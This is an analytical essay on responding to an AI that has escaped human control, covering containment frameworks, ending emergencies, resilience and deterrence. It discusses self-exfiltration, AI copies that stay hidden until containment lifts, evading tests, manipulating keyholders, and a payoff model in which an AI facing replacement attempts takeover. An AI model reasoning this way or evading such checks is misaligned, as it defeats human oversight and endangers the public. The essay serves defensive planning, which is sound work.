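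Smith and colleagues make a modest case for games, which they consider useful when people do not yet understand which factors matter in a problem or how these are related. An exercise can show that two sensible responses rule each other out, or that nobody in the room knows who has the authority to shut down a factory's robots. It can't show how likely the AI is to win, because the designers choose the AI's abilities and someone has to decide whether its moves succeed. An exercise on this subject would be more useful if it opened six months after the shutdown, with no sign of the AI and the public demanding that networks be restored.

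### Containment, neutralisation and recovery

Gruetzemacher's framework, published in May 2026, sets out the fullest sequence of steps to take after an AI escapes control. The first step is to determine whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The framework has no response plan for impossible cases, because none would work. Gruetzemacher instead recommends resilience work beforehand, to make as many of those cases as possible extremely costly rather than impossible.

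The next division is between adversarial incidents, in which an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental ones, in which people lose control because they depend on AI or because systems interact too fast for them to intervene. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers that are automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. In adversarial incidents, officials need a series of escalating measures, each of which they authorise deliberately and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

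Both kinds of response come in three classes of severity.

| Class | Scale of the measures | Examples against an adversary | Examples after an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No significant limits on critical infrastructure; at most, disruption of one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, deploying AI against the AI | Automatic kill switches, requiring human approval |
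| 1 | Significant restrictions on critical infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns across several countries at once |

Gruetzemacher suggests that officials move up to a stronger class of measures when the incident is doing about as much damage as those measures would. Class 2 would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so it is reserved for cases where the disempowerment of humanity is imminent. The rule suits harm that grows visibly but would work badly against an AI that spread quietly. Such an AI might not do enough damage to justify Class 1 until it was too widespread for Class 1 to work. Officials would do better to compare the damage a measure would do with the harm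 they expect if they don't take it.

Adversaries also differ in capability and in how deeply they are embedded in important systems. A capable AI that has just escaped and has no backups yet is in what Gruetzemacher calls the "self-exfiltration window", when quick action can still catch it. A capable and deeply embedded AI is the worst case and would probably produce a contested state. A swarm of less capable agents is hard to eradicate because the agents are spread across cloud servers and consumer devices and keep copying themselves. This is close to the endemic state. The framework includes adversaries that are likely to persist, but it applies the same steps to them as to the others.

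Containment comes first. It works by denying the AI what it needs, which may include data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. At this stage, the AI's "survival in a contained state is permissible".

The next step is threat neutralisation, which must come before anyone lifts the containment measures, because lifting them too early "essentially resets the clock". A second round might be worse than the first because the defenders would have used up emergency supplies and much of the public's patience, though they might also recognise the AI's methods sooner.

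Neutralisation is also the step for which defenders have the weakest tools. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considered electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools, and found none of them reliable against an AI that had spread worldwide. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

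Vermeer discusses using a "hunter/killer" AI to track down the rogue one and delete it. Gruetzemacher considers it better suited to neutralisation than to containment, because it cannot immediately cut off the power or networks that the rogue AI depends on. Vermeer notes that the hunter could use whole data centres while its target scavenged for computing power. But a hunter given enough freedom to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

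Recovery is the last step, and how far it could go before the AI was fully neutralised would depend on which measures were still in force. If electricity had returned but networks were still off, a hospital could run its scanners but not send the images to a specialist in another city. Gruetzemacher would also judge a recovery by whether people kept the ability to change course, and would consider it inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power. Long containment makes such a concentration of power more likely, because somebody has to hold emergency powers throughout.

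### Whether permanent containment is a third outcome

Gruetzemacher counts indefinite containment as a "surefire" way to neutralise the threat. For example, the authorities could restore power but keep networks and consumer devices disconnected. The AI would probably not reveal itself, and people would be increasingly tempted to reconnect.

"Neutralisation" is a loose term for this, because the AI would still exist and could become dangerous again as soon as someone reconnected the cables. In the terms used here, it is containment without elimination. It is less clear whether it belongs under "extremely costly", "impossible", or neither.

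There is a good argument that the framework is complete. If people can keep an AI confined for as long as they like, they have regained control at great expense, which is what "extremely costly" means. Societies pay to contain many other dangers, such as nuclear waste. Besides, the first level sorts incidents by how hard it is to regain control, so Gruetzemacher never intended it as a list of outcomes.

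But the definition behind that first level, from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, covers AI systems operating outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher says that a contained AI might still be operating that way within a confined environment. People would then control the AI's surroundings but not the AI itself, and they would have to keep paying for containment indefinitely. If containment cost 2 per cent of a year's economic output every year, fifty years of it would cost a full year's output, and the AI would be no closer to elimination. A government in that position could reasonably describe regaining control as either extremely costly or impossible.

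The practical argument for a third outcome is stronger. The response plan for extremely costly incidents is meant to end, and the work on impossible ones happens before they start. Permanent containment would need a standing agency with its own budget, laws to keep certain networks apart, inspectors to check that nobody had reconnected them, and regular reviews of whether containment was still worthwhile. A response plan that ended with recovery would include none of these. The outcome therefore passes the earlier test for a new category, because it requires actions that the existing categories don't.

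Permanent containment would fit best as a branch under "extremely costly", not as a third option beside "impossible". A government would probably not choose it at the start, but would end up there when neutralisation stalled. Containment could later end if engineers found a better way to search, or if someone reconnected the wrong network.

Governments would probably be as reluctant to disconnect whole networks permanently as to replace them. Permanent containment might instead mean that they reopen most networks, keep a few kinds of equipment offline and settle for the endemic state.

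### Plans that stop at containment

RAND's general guide, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), came out ten months before Gruetzemacher's framework. It defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Its summary groups the recommendations under detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. The recommendations include a shared definition, regular drills at AI companies, and fast, flexible containment measures.

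None of the recommendations in the summary covers how an incident ends or what to do if it doesn't. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it, but they recommend better containment research and stronger prevention rather than arrangements for a long conflict. They had reason to concentrate on the start of an incident, since they also found no clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response. But officials may hesitate to start a shutdown that they don't know how to finish, and the delay would give the AI more time to spread.

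China's approach also assumes that the emergency will end. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) explains that Chinese authorities are extending their general emergency framework to advanced AI. The framework has four phases: prevent, warn, respond and recover. A persistent AI would either keep the country in the response phase or require it to respond and recover at the same time for years. The closest thing to a plan without an end date is the "perennial suspension" that Stix and colleagues recommend for a society that has not yet lost control.

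Not all of these works are independent of one another. Vermeer co-authored the Robot Insurgency report, two of Somani's co-authors commented on Vermeer's paper, and Gruetzemacher was one of its peer reviewers. A small group has done much of the thinking about this problem, and its members could easily share the same blind spots.

### Declaring the emergency over

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the EA Forum, asks who decides that an AI incident has become an international emergency. Someone would also have to decide when the emergency was over, which could be harder because a mistake would restart the crisis.

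Declaring an emergency over can mean that the threat is gone or only that emergency measures are no longer the right way to deal with it. The World Health Organization meant the latter in May 2023, when it ended the global emergency over COVID-19 while the virus was still circulating worldwide. By contrast, it declares an Ebola outbreak over only after 42 days without a new case, which is twice the longest incubation period. A government could end an AI emergency as the WHO did with COVID-19, while removal teams kept working, but it would need evidence that the AI was gone to declare it over in the sense used for Ebola.

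The Ebola rule works because the virus cannot decide to wait. Suppose that when the main search finishes there is a 30 per cent chance that a copy of the AI has survived, and that a surviving copy has a 10 per cent chance of revealing itself each month. After a year of silence, the chance that a copy remains is 11 per cent. Now suppose the 30 per cent is made up of a 15 per cent chance of a copy like that and a 15 per cent chance of one that will do nothing until containment ends. After a silent year the chance that a copy remains is still 22 per cent, and it will never fall below about 18 per cent however long the silence lasts.

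This also affects how long the defenders should wait. If a new outbreak would do as much harm as 200 months of containment, another month of waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of catching a copy in that month is greater than one in 200. In the first case, the defenders should wait 20 months, and the remaining risk is 5 per cent. In the second, they should stop after 12 months even though the risk is 22 per cent, because waiting longer will not catch a copy that does not move. They would then have to accept the risk, find another way to search, or commit to permanent containment.

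Under Gruetzemacher's framework, officials are supposed to keep each measure in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher treats verification as outside the scope of the paper and does not settle what evidence would be good enough, so the decision to lift containment depends on a test that nobody has designed.

Warning systems do not show that the danger has passed. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 based on observed signs such as deception or unauthorised use of resources. Level 1 means that the signs appear only in research, and a world with a perfectly hidden AI could look like that. At Level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The scale is meant to warn of trouble, but an anxious government might use it as proof that trouble had passed.

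Investigators could get better evidence by searching for the AI than by waiting for it to act. They could compare records of where the model had been copied with the copies they had destroyed. Players in RAND's exercise wanted to capture and analyse versions of the AI. Testing a captured copy might show whether it was inclined to hide and wait, unless it recognised the test. Defenders could also reopen one isolated region first, with its computers in the diagnostic "safe mode" that Gruetzemacher recommends after an incident, and watch what happened. A patient AI might wait for the rest of the world to reopen, so a trial without incident would be only partly reassuring.

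It is also unclear who should make the decision. The developer would know the model best and hold many of the records, but it would want to reopen its business, and few people would trust a company whose AI had just escaped. National governments have the authority to lift their own measures, but a country that reopens too soon can expose all the others. If each of 40 countries independently had a 2 per cent chance of reopening too soon in a given month, there would be a 55 per cent chance that at least one did.

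An international body could coordinate the reopening of networks. Chatham House, a research institute in London, has suggested building on existing bodies. For example, the Financial Stability Board could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI, and the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies could write protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. Either might act faster than governments negotiating a new treaty, though neither could order a country to keep its networks closed.

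Dividing the decision in two would probably help. A technical panel could estimate the chance that a copy had survived and publish its reasons, and elected governments could decide whether to live with that chance. If the panel did both, it would come under pressure to report a low risk whenever the public was tired of containment.

In Gruetzemacher's thought experiment, the hidden program restarts the AI when the news indicates that governments are relaxing their emergency measures, so announcing the end of the emergency could trigger it even if the decision was sound. Defenders might try to exploit this by staging a false reopening and waiting for the AI to reappear, but they would have to fool the public as well, because the program reads the same news.

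## What resilience work is worth against an adversary that remains

Planners can judge a city's resilience to earthquakes by how quickly life returns to normal, but a country that cannot tell whether an AI is gone may need its emergency systems for decades. Resilience work can still lower humans' chance of losing in a given year, raise their chance of eliminating the AI, or reduce the harm from each year of conflict. These effects are worth separating because they change the length of the conflict in different ways.

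### Better odds and longer conflicts

As before, $l$ is the yearly chance of defeat and $r$ is the yearly chance of elimination. In the two-exit model, the chance of eventual defeat is $D=l/(l+r)$, and the conflict lasts $T=1/(l+r)$ years on average. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm from one year of conflict without resilience work.

| Effect of the work | Elimination per year | Defeat per year | Eventual defeat | Average length | Average harm during the conflict |
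|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 5% | 33% | 6.7 years | 6.7 |
| Halves the chance of defeat | 10% | 2.5% | 20% | 8 years | 8 |
| Doubles the chance of elimination | 20% | 5% | 20% | 4 years | 4 |
| Halves the harm per year | 10% | 5% | 33% | 6.7 years | 3.3 |
| Halves both chances | 5% | 2.5% | 33% | 13.3 years | 13.3 |

Halving the chance of defeat improves the final odds exactly as much as doubling the chance of elimination. But halving the chance of defeat also lengthens the average conflict by more than a year, because some conflicts that humans would have lost early now continue.

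Whether that exchange is good depends on how bad defeat would be. If defeat is as bad as $L$ years of conflict, the total expected harm is $DL+T$ at the original level of yearly harm. Halving the chance of defeat then reduces the total if $L$ is more than 10, but does more good than halving the yearly harm only if $L$ is more than 35. In a conflict where both rates start ten times lower, the second threshold rises to 350, so people have more reason to spend money on making a slow conflict bearable. Someone who cares mainly about the very long term would put $L$ far above either threshold and prioritize avoiding defeat.

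In this model, if nobody can eliminate the AI, better defences can only postpone defeat. Cutting the yearly chance of defeat from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent lowers the chance of defeat within 50 years from 22 to 12 per cent, which the people alive in those years would presumably value.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, considers yearly harm in terms of competition between countries and companies. Jackson expects damaging AI incidents to become a permanent part of life and argues that success depends on the benefit from AI minus the losses from these incidents. By that measure, a country that gained 5 per cent of its income each year from AI and lost 4 per cent to incidents would do worse than one that gained 3 per cent and lost 1 per cent. Most of the incidents Jackson has in mind are accidents, but the same calculation would apply to an endemic AI.

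### When extra time helps

Some measures slow both sides. If governments divide a continent's networks into separate pieces, it may be harder for the AI to reach the power grid and for investigators to trace the AI. If both chances halve, as in the last row of the table, the conflict lasts twice as long and the odds of each outcome stay the same.

The extra time is useful if the defenders improve faster than the AI. The next table shows the chance of eventual defeat if, after ten years, one side makes a breakthrough that doubles its yearly chance of winning.

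| Yearly chances at the start | No breakthrough | Defenders' breakthrough | AI's breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 10% elimination, 5% defeat | 33% | 31% | 37% |
| Both halved | 33% | 27% | 41% |
| Only the chance of defeat halved | 20% | 18% | 24% |

The breakthrough matters more in the slowed conflict because 46 per cent of slowed conflicts are still going after ten years, compared with 20 per cent at the original rates. Defenders might use the extra time to replace vulnerable equipment or build aligned AI systems that can help them search, but the AI might use it to gather computing power and train a successor. A measure that only delays the outcome is therefore a gamble unless it is paired with a way to keep the AI from growing, such as control over large numbers of chips.

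Halving only the chance of defeat still helps in every column. Even if the AI makes the breakthrough, humans lose 24 per cent of these conflicts instead of 37 per cent.

### Gruetzemacher's two forms of resilience

Gruetzemacher divides resilience work into efforts to keep the worst incidents recoverable and efforts to make the harm from containment itself survivable.

For the first form, experts would list every way in which regaining control could become impossible, then find measures to prevent each one. Gruetzemacher gives two examples of conditions that society could try to guarantee:

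- robots stop working unless human-controlled infrastructure regularly renews their authorisation, and their hardware enforces this so that software cannot override it;
- people can shut down any large power plant or grid by hand, and restarting it requires two people to identify themselves in person.

Monitoring the equipment used to make dangerous pathogens would close off another route. Gruetzemacher presents resilience as politically easier than pausing AI development and technically more certain than solving alignment. That may be true of individual measures, but the full programme is much harder. Gruetzemacher also says it is unclear which organisation could manage it, and that many measures would do little unless most of the world adopted them.

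Resilience to containment involves more familiar preparations, such as backup power and reserves of food and medicine. These directly reduce the harm of each year of conflict. They could also raise the chance of elimination, because officials are more likely to order a shutdown and keep it in force if they know that people will not starve.

In the earlier example about ending an emergency, the defenders should keep watching for 20 months, which leaves a 5 per cent chance that a copy remains. If preparations halved the monthly harm of containment but left the harm of an outbreak unchanged, the defenders should keep watching for about 27 months, which would reduce that chance to about 2.5 per cent.

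### Deterring an AI

Gruetzemacher also claims that both forms of resilience deter AI takeover attempts. An AI would be less sure of success and would have more reason to believe that governments would carry out a drastic shutdown. A country cannot credibly threaten to turn off the power if doing so would kill much of its own population.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and continued operation under human control at 0.3. It should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 30 per cent, so resilience that lowers the chance from 40 to 20 per cent deters it. But if its developer is about to replace it, continued operation may be worth only 0.05, and a 20 per cent chance is then enough to justify an attempt. Gruetzemacher recognises that an AI expecting replacement might take large risks.

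Deterrence also works only if the AI knows about the defences, but disclosing them may help it find gaps. A government could announce that it had six months of food in storage without saying where, but it would be harder to prove that grid operators could run a city's power supply by hand without showing how.

Against an AI that has already broken out, deterrence comes too late to prevent the first attempt. It might still discourage hidden copies from trying again. That would lower the chance of defeat, but copies that stay quiet are harder to find, so the chance of eliminating the AI might fall too. In a stalemate, resilience should get humans better terms because fighting would do them less harm. With the numbers from the bargaining model, cutting the humans' cost of war from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the smallest share they would accept from 0.5 to 0.55. The same change also narrows the range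 of deals that both sides prefer to war, which leaves less room for error.

### Limits that apply to a superintelligence

Defences that depend on outthinking a much more intelligent adversary seem futile. Gruetzemacher, drawing on a 2025 RAND working paper by Geist and Moon, proposes relying instead on physical and mathematical limits that no amount of intelligence can remove. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* describes one such limit. In a chaotic system, uncertainties too small to measure grow until they ruin any detailed forecast. For example, an AI could not plan a campaign around the exact weather several months ahead, however well it understood the atmosphere.

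In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater try to build security on limits of this kind. In their main example, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. Alice and Bob add protections as AIvan's assumed abilities grow. They take their encryption keys offline, shield their equipment so that no signals leak out, and switch to encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a secret string of truly random digits as long as the message and never reused.

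Someone who intercepts a message encrypted with a one-time pad, but doesn't have the pad, learns only the message's length. Every message of that length fits the intercepted text equally well, so more computing power does not help. Most other encryption depends on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard, and an AI that is good at mathematics might find a way to solve them. Some of the limits that Vermeer and Heitzenrater rely on are therefore more secure than others.

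Alice and Bob still have to deliver the pad and keep it hidden, which gives AIvan a reason to target people instead of the code. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is uncertain and may expose the AI, especially if several people have to agree. If AIvan has an independent 20 per cent chance of persuading each of three keyholders, its chance of persuading all three is 0.8 per cent. But a persistent adversary can keep trying, and over 50 attempts its chance of succeeding at least once rises to 33 per cent. The defence therefore depends on whether people report the failed attempts. At least one keyholder refuses in each of these, and if that person reports the approach, investigators get another chance to find the source.

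This fits the aims of Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who hope their defences will make attacks slower, require more resources and be easier to detect. In the two-exit model, those effects would lower the chance of defeat and raise the chance of elimination. Vermeer and Heitzenrater do not promise perfect protection, and they call the feasibility of reliable safeguards a hypothesis.

### Feeding people without industry

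Gruetzemacher considers food the easiest place to start on resilience to containment, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe. In *Feeding Everyone*, Denkenberger and Pearce (2015) estimated that humanity could feed itself for five years after a disaster that killed crops or blocked sunlight, using foods such as mushrooms and methane-grown bacteria. That estimate assumes that most infrastructure survives and that countries keep cooperating and trading. A conflict with an AI could disable industry and trade without blocking sunlight.

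Denkenberger, Cole and colleagues (2017), in *Feeding Everyone if the Sun is Obscured and Industry is Disabled*, considered losing both sunlight and industry for ten years. The foods they studied include calories extracted from leaves, and mushrooms grown on dead trees, with the leftovers fed to cattle and rabbits. They concluded that these solutions could feed everyone if some minimal preparation is done beforehand.

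The closest match to an AI conflict is a loss of industry alone. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, modelled the effect of a worldwide electricity failure on maize, rice, soybeans and wheat. In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel for their machinery and roughly a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but electric irrigation pumps have stopped. Yields fall by 15 to 37 per cent, depending on the crop. From the second year, these stocks are gone and yields are 35 to 48 per cent below normal. Running out of stocks increases the soybean loss from 15 to 42 per cent but hardly changes the loss for rice.

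These losses are probably underestimates for the scenario, because the model could not include improved crop varieties. But the scenario is also extreme, since it would require either a very successful attack on the world's power grids or the most drastic kind of containment, lasting more than a year. A contested state in which some regions lost power for weeks at a time should do less damage to harvests.

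Trade would spread the shortage. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) name globally coordinated cyberattacks as one possible cause of such a collapse. Their simulation used the second-year yields from Moersdorf and colleagues and cut each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. Most countries lost between a quarter and a half of their food imports. Trade could fall further, because the simulation left out damage to ports and export bans by governments trying to feed their own people. The AI might also choose its targets, and five countries (China, the United States, India, Russia and Brazil) grow most of the world's wheat, maize, rice and soybeans.

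David Denkenberger is a co-author of all four of these papers, so they aren't independent checks on one another.

### Stockpiles and capacities that people can renew

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, which compares such preparations with AI safety work, rejects the most obvious one, storing years of food, arguing that it would cost too much, take many years to build up and make present malnutrition worse. Protecting the grid is also expensive. In the United States, it would cost roughly $20 billion to protect against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses alone, and more to cover cyberattacks as well.

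A conflict with an AI that remains could also outlast stockpiled supplies. With the original rates, a one-year food stockpile covers 15 per cent of the expected years of conflict, and a five-year stockpile covers 56 per cent. If both rates are ten times lower, a five-year stockpile covers only 7 per cent. The AI might also learn from inventory records when supplies were running low, and wait until then to attack.

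Stockpiles are more useful as a bridge to replacement supplies. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different regions could cope with global catastrophes, describes stores of critical industrial goods as a buffer until people find local substitutes. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) makes a similar case for the United States, where large food reserves would allow more time to scale up other ways of producing food. The paper assumes that infrastructure is otherwise undamaged, which a country at war with an AI could not count on. The size of such a stockpile should depend on how long the replacement takes to set up. A country that needed nine months to switch to other foods might want a year's supply, whether it expected the conflict to last three years or thirty.

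Some farms have capacities that people could keep using. *Resilience in Agriculture*, a study of German farmers, reports that dairy farms that normally use milking robots could go back to milking by hand. They might get less milk, but the cows would not fall ill. Some farms have emergency generators, but a generator is another stockpile because it stops when the fuel runs out. Wind turbines and solar panels last longer, provided their controls work without a network. *ALLFED's 2025 Highlights*, from a group that researches food in disasters, lists a study of modified cars that generate electricity from wood gas.

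The ability to run infrastructure by hand has to be maintained. After ten quiet years with an endemic AI, many of the people who remembered how to run a water plant by hand would have retired. A day of manual operation each year would cost money, but it would also reveal which plants could no longer do it. *No Place to Hide?* finds that regions that use few industrial inputs are expected to keep roughly their present food production after an infrastructure collapse. But such regions tend to produce less per hectare to begin with, so low-input farming isn't an easy solution for everyone.

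Separating networks can also be a lasting defence. In the contagion model, dividing the earlier example's 400 vulnerable machines into two isolated groups reduces the average time the infection takes to die out by chance from about twenty years to a little over two, even if both groups start out infected. This assumes that defenders keep cleaning machines at the same rate and that nobody reconnects the groups. If the separation slows the defenders' own work enough, it becomes one of the measures that only prolong the conflict.

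### A superior adversary, weak points and complacency

People who expect a superintelligence to win anyway see little point in these preparations. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to Vermeer and Heitzenrater on the EA Forum, takes this view seriously without fully accepting it. The post argues that many of the proposed safeguards have already failed against human attackers. For example, Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, got into machines that had no connection to the internet. Improving security everywhere could take years, which is too slow if AI capabilities advance quickly. Encryption offers no protection against a weapon based on science that humans have not discovered.

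Resilience work would probably be useless against some adversaries, but nobody knows in advance which kind they will face. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the AI is certain to win and a 30 per cent chance that the original two-exit rates apply. Humans then lose 80 per cent of the time. Halving the rate of defeat in the winnable cases lowers this to 76 per cent. The gain is less than a third of what it would be if every conflict were winnable, but cutting the chance of permanent disempowerment by 4 percentage points could still justify a great deal of spending. The post also argues that the work is worth trying, partly because defences around infrastructure would protect against an AI from any developer, including one that a criminal had deliberately released.

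A more practical objection is that the AI will attack whatever is least protected. The same post describes a hypothetical AI that kills 1 per cent of the world's population and frightens the rest into submission. It could try to do this through weapons, food, water, nuclear power stations or hacked cars. Suppose it has ten routes and a 5 per cent chance of success each year by whichever it chooses. Closing nine of them would leave that chance unchanged.

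In practice the routes are unlikely to be equally good, and closing the best ones forces the AI to use others that are slower or easier to notice. If the AI's chance of success stayed at 5 per cent but the extra exposure doubled the defenders' chance of eliminating it, humans would eventually lose 20 per cent of conflicts instead of 33. Food supplies and manual controls also reduce the harm whichever route the AI takes, though it could attack those too. Gruetzemacher's warning that defences designed for human attackers may not be enough applies here, because a criminal gang may give up after finding nine routes closed, but an AI that can run many copies may try them all.

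The remaining worry is that preparing for a conflict will weaken efforts to prevent one. If an outbreak has a 10 per cent chance of happening and humans lose a third of such conflicts, the overall risk of defeat is 3.3 per cent. Preparation that halves the yearly chance of defeat during a conflict lowers this risk to 2 per cent. But if people felt safer and took more risks with AI, raising the chance of an outbreak to 17 per cent, the benefit would be gone and the expected number of years in conflict would be double what it was without the preparation.

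No one has measured whether preparation has this effect on AI policy, but it could. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends greater resilience as part of a strategy that explicitly does not restrict the pace of AI progress. A government that wanted to avoid restrictions could adopt the strategy and say it had dealt with the danger. Gruetzemacher promotes resilience as politically easier than a pause, but that advantage could also make a pause less likely.

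Resilience work might also increase support for prevention. Governments are unlikely to spend billions on protection against an AI they do not consider dangerous, as the EA Forum post points out, so both kinds of work may need the same public concern. Officials who practised running a country without networks might also become keener to avoid having to do it. Some measures serve both purposes. Gruetzemacher wants AI companies to report worrying behaviour and build automatic cut-offs into their systems, because without major regulation they are probably the only ones who could stop an adversarial AI before containment began to disrupt everyone else.
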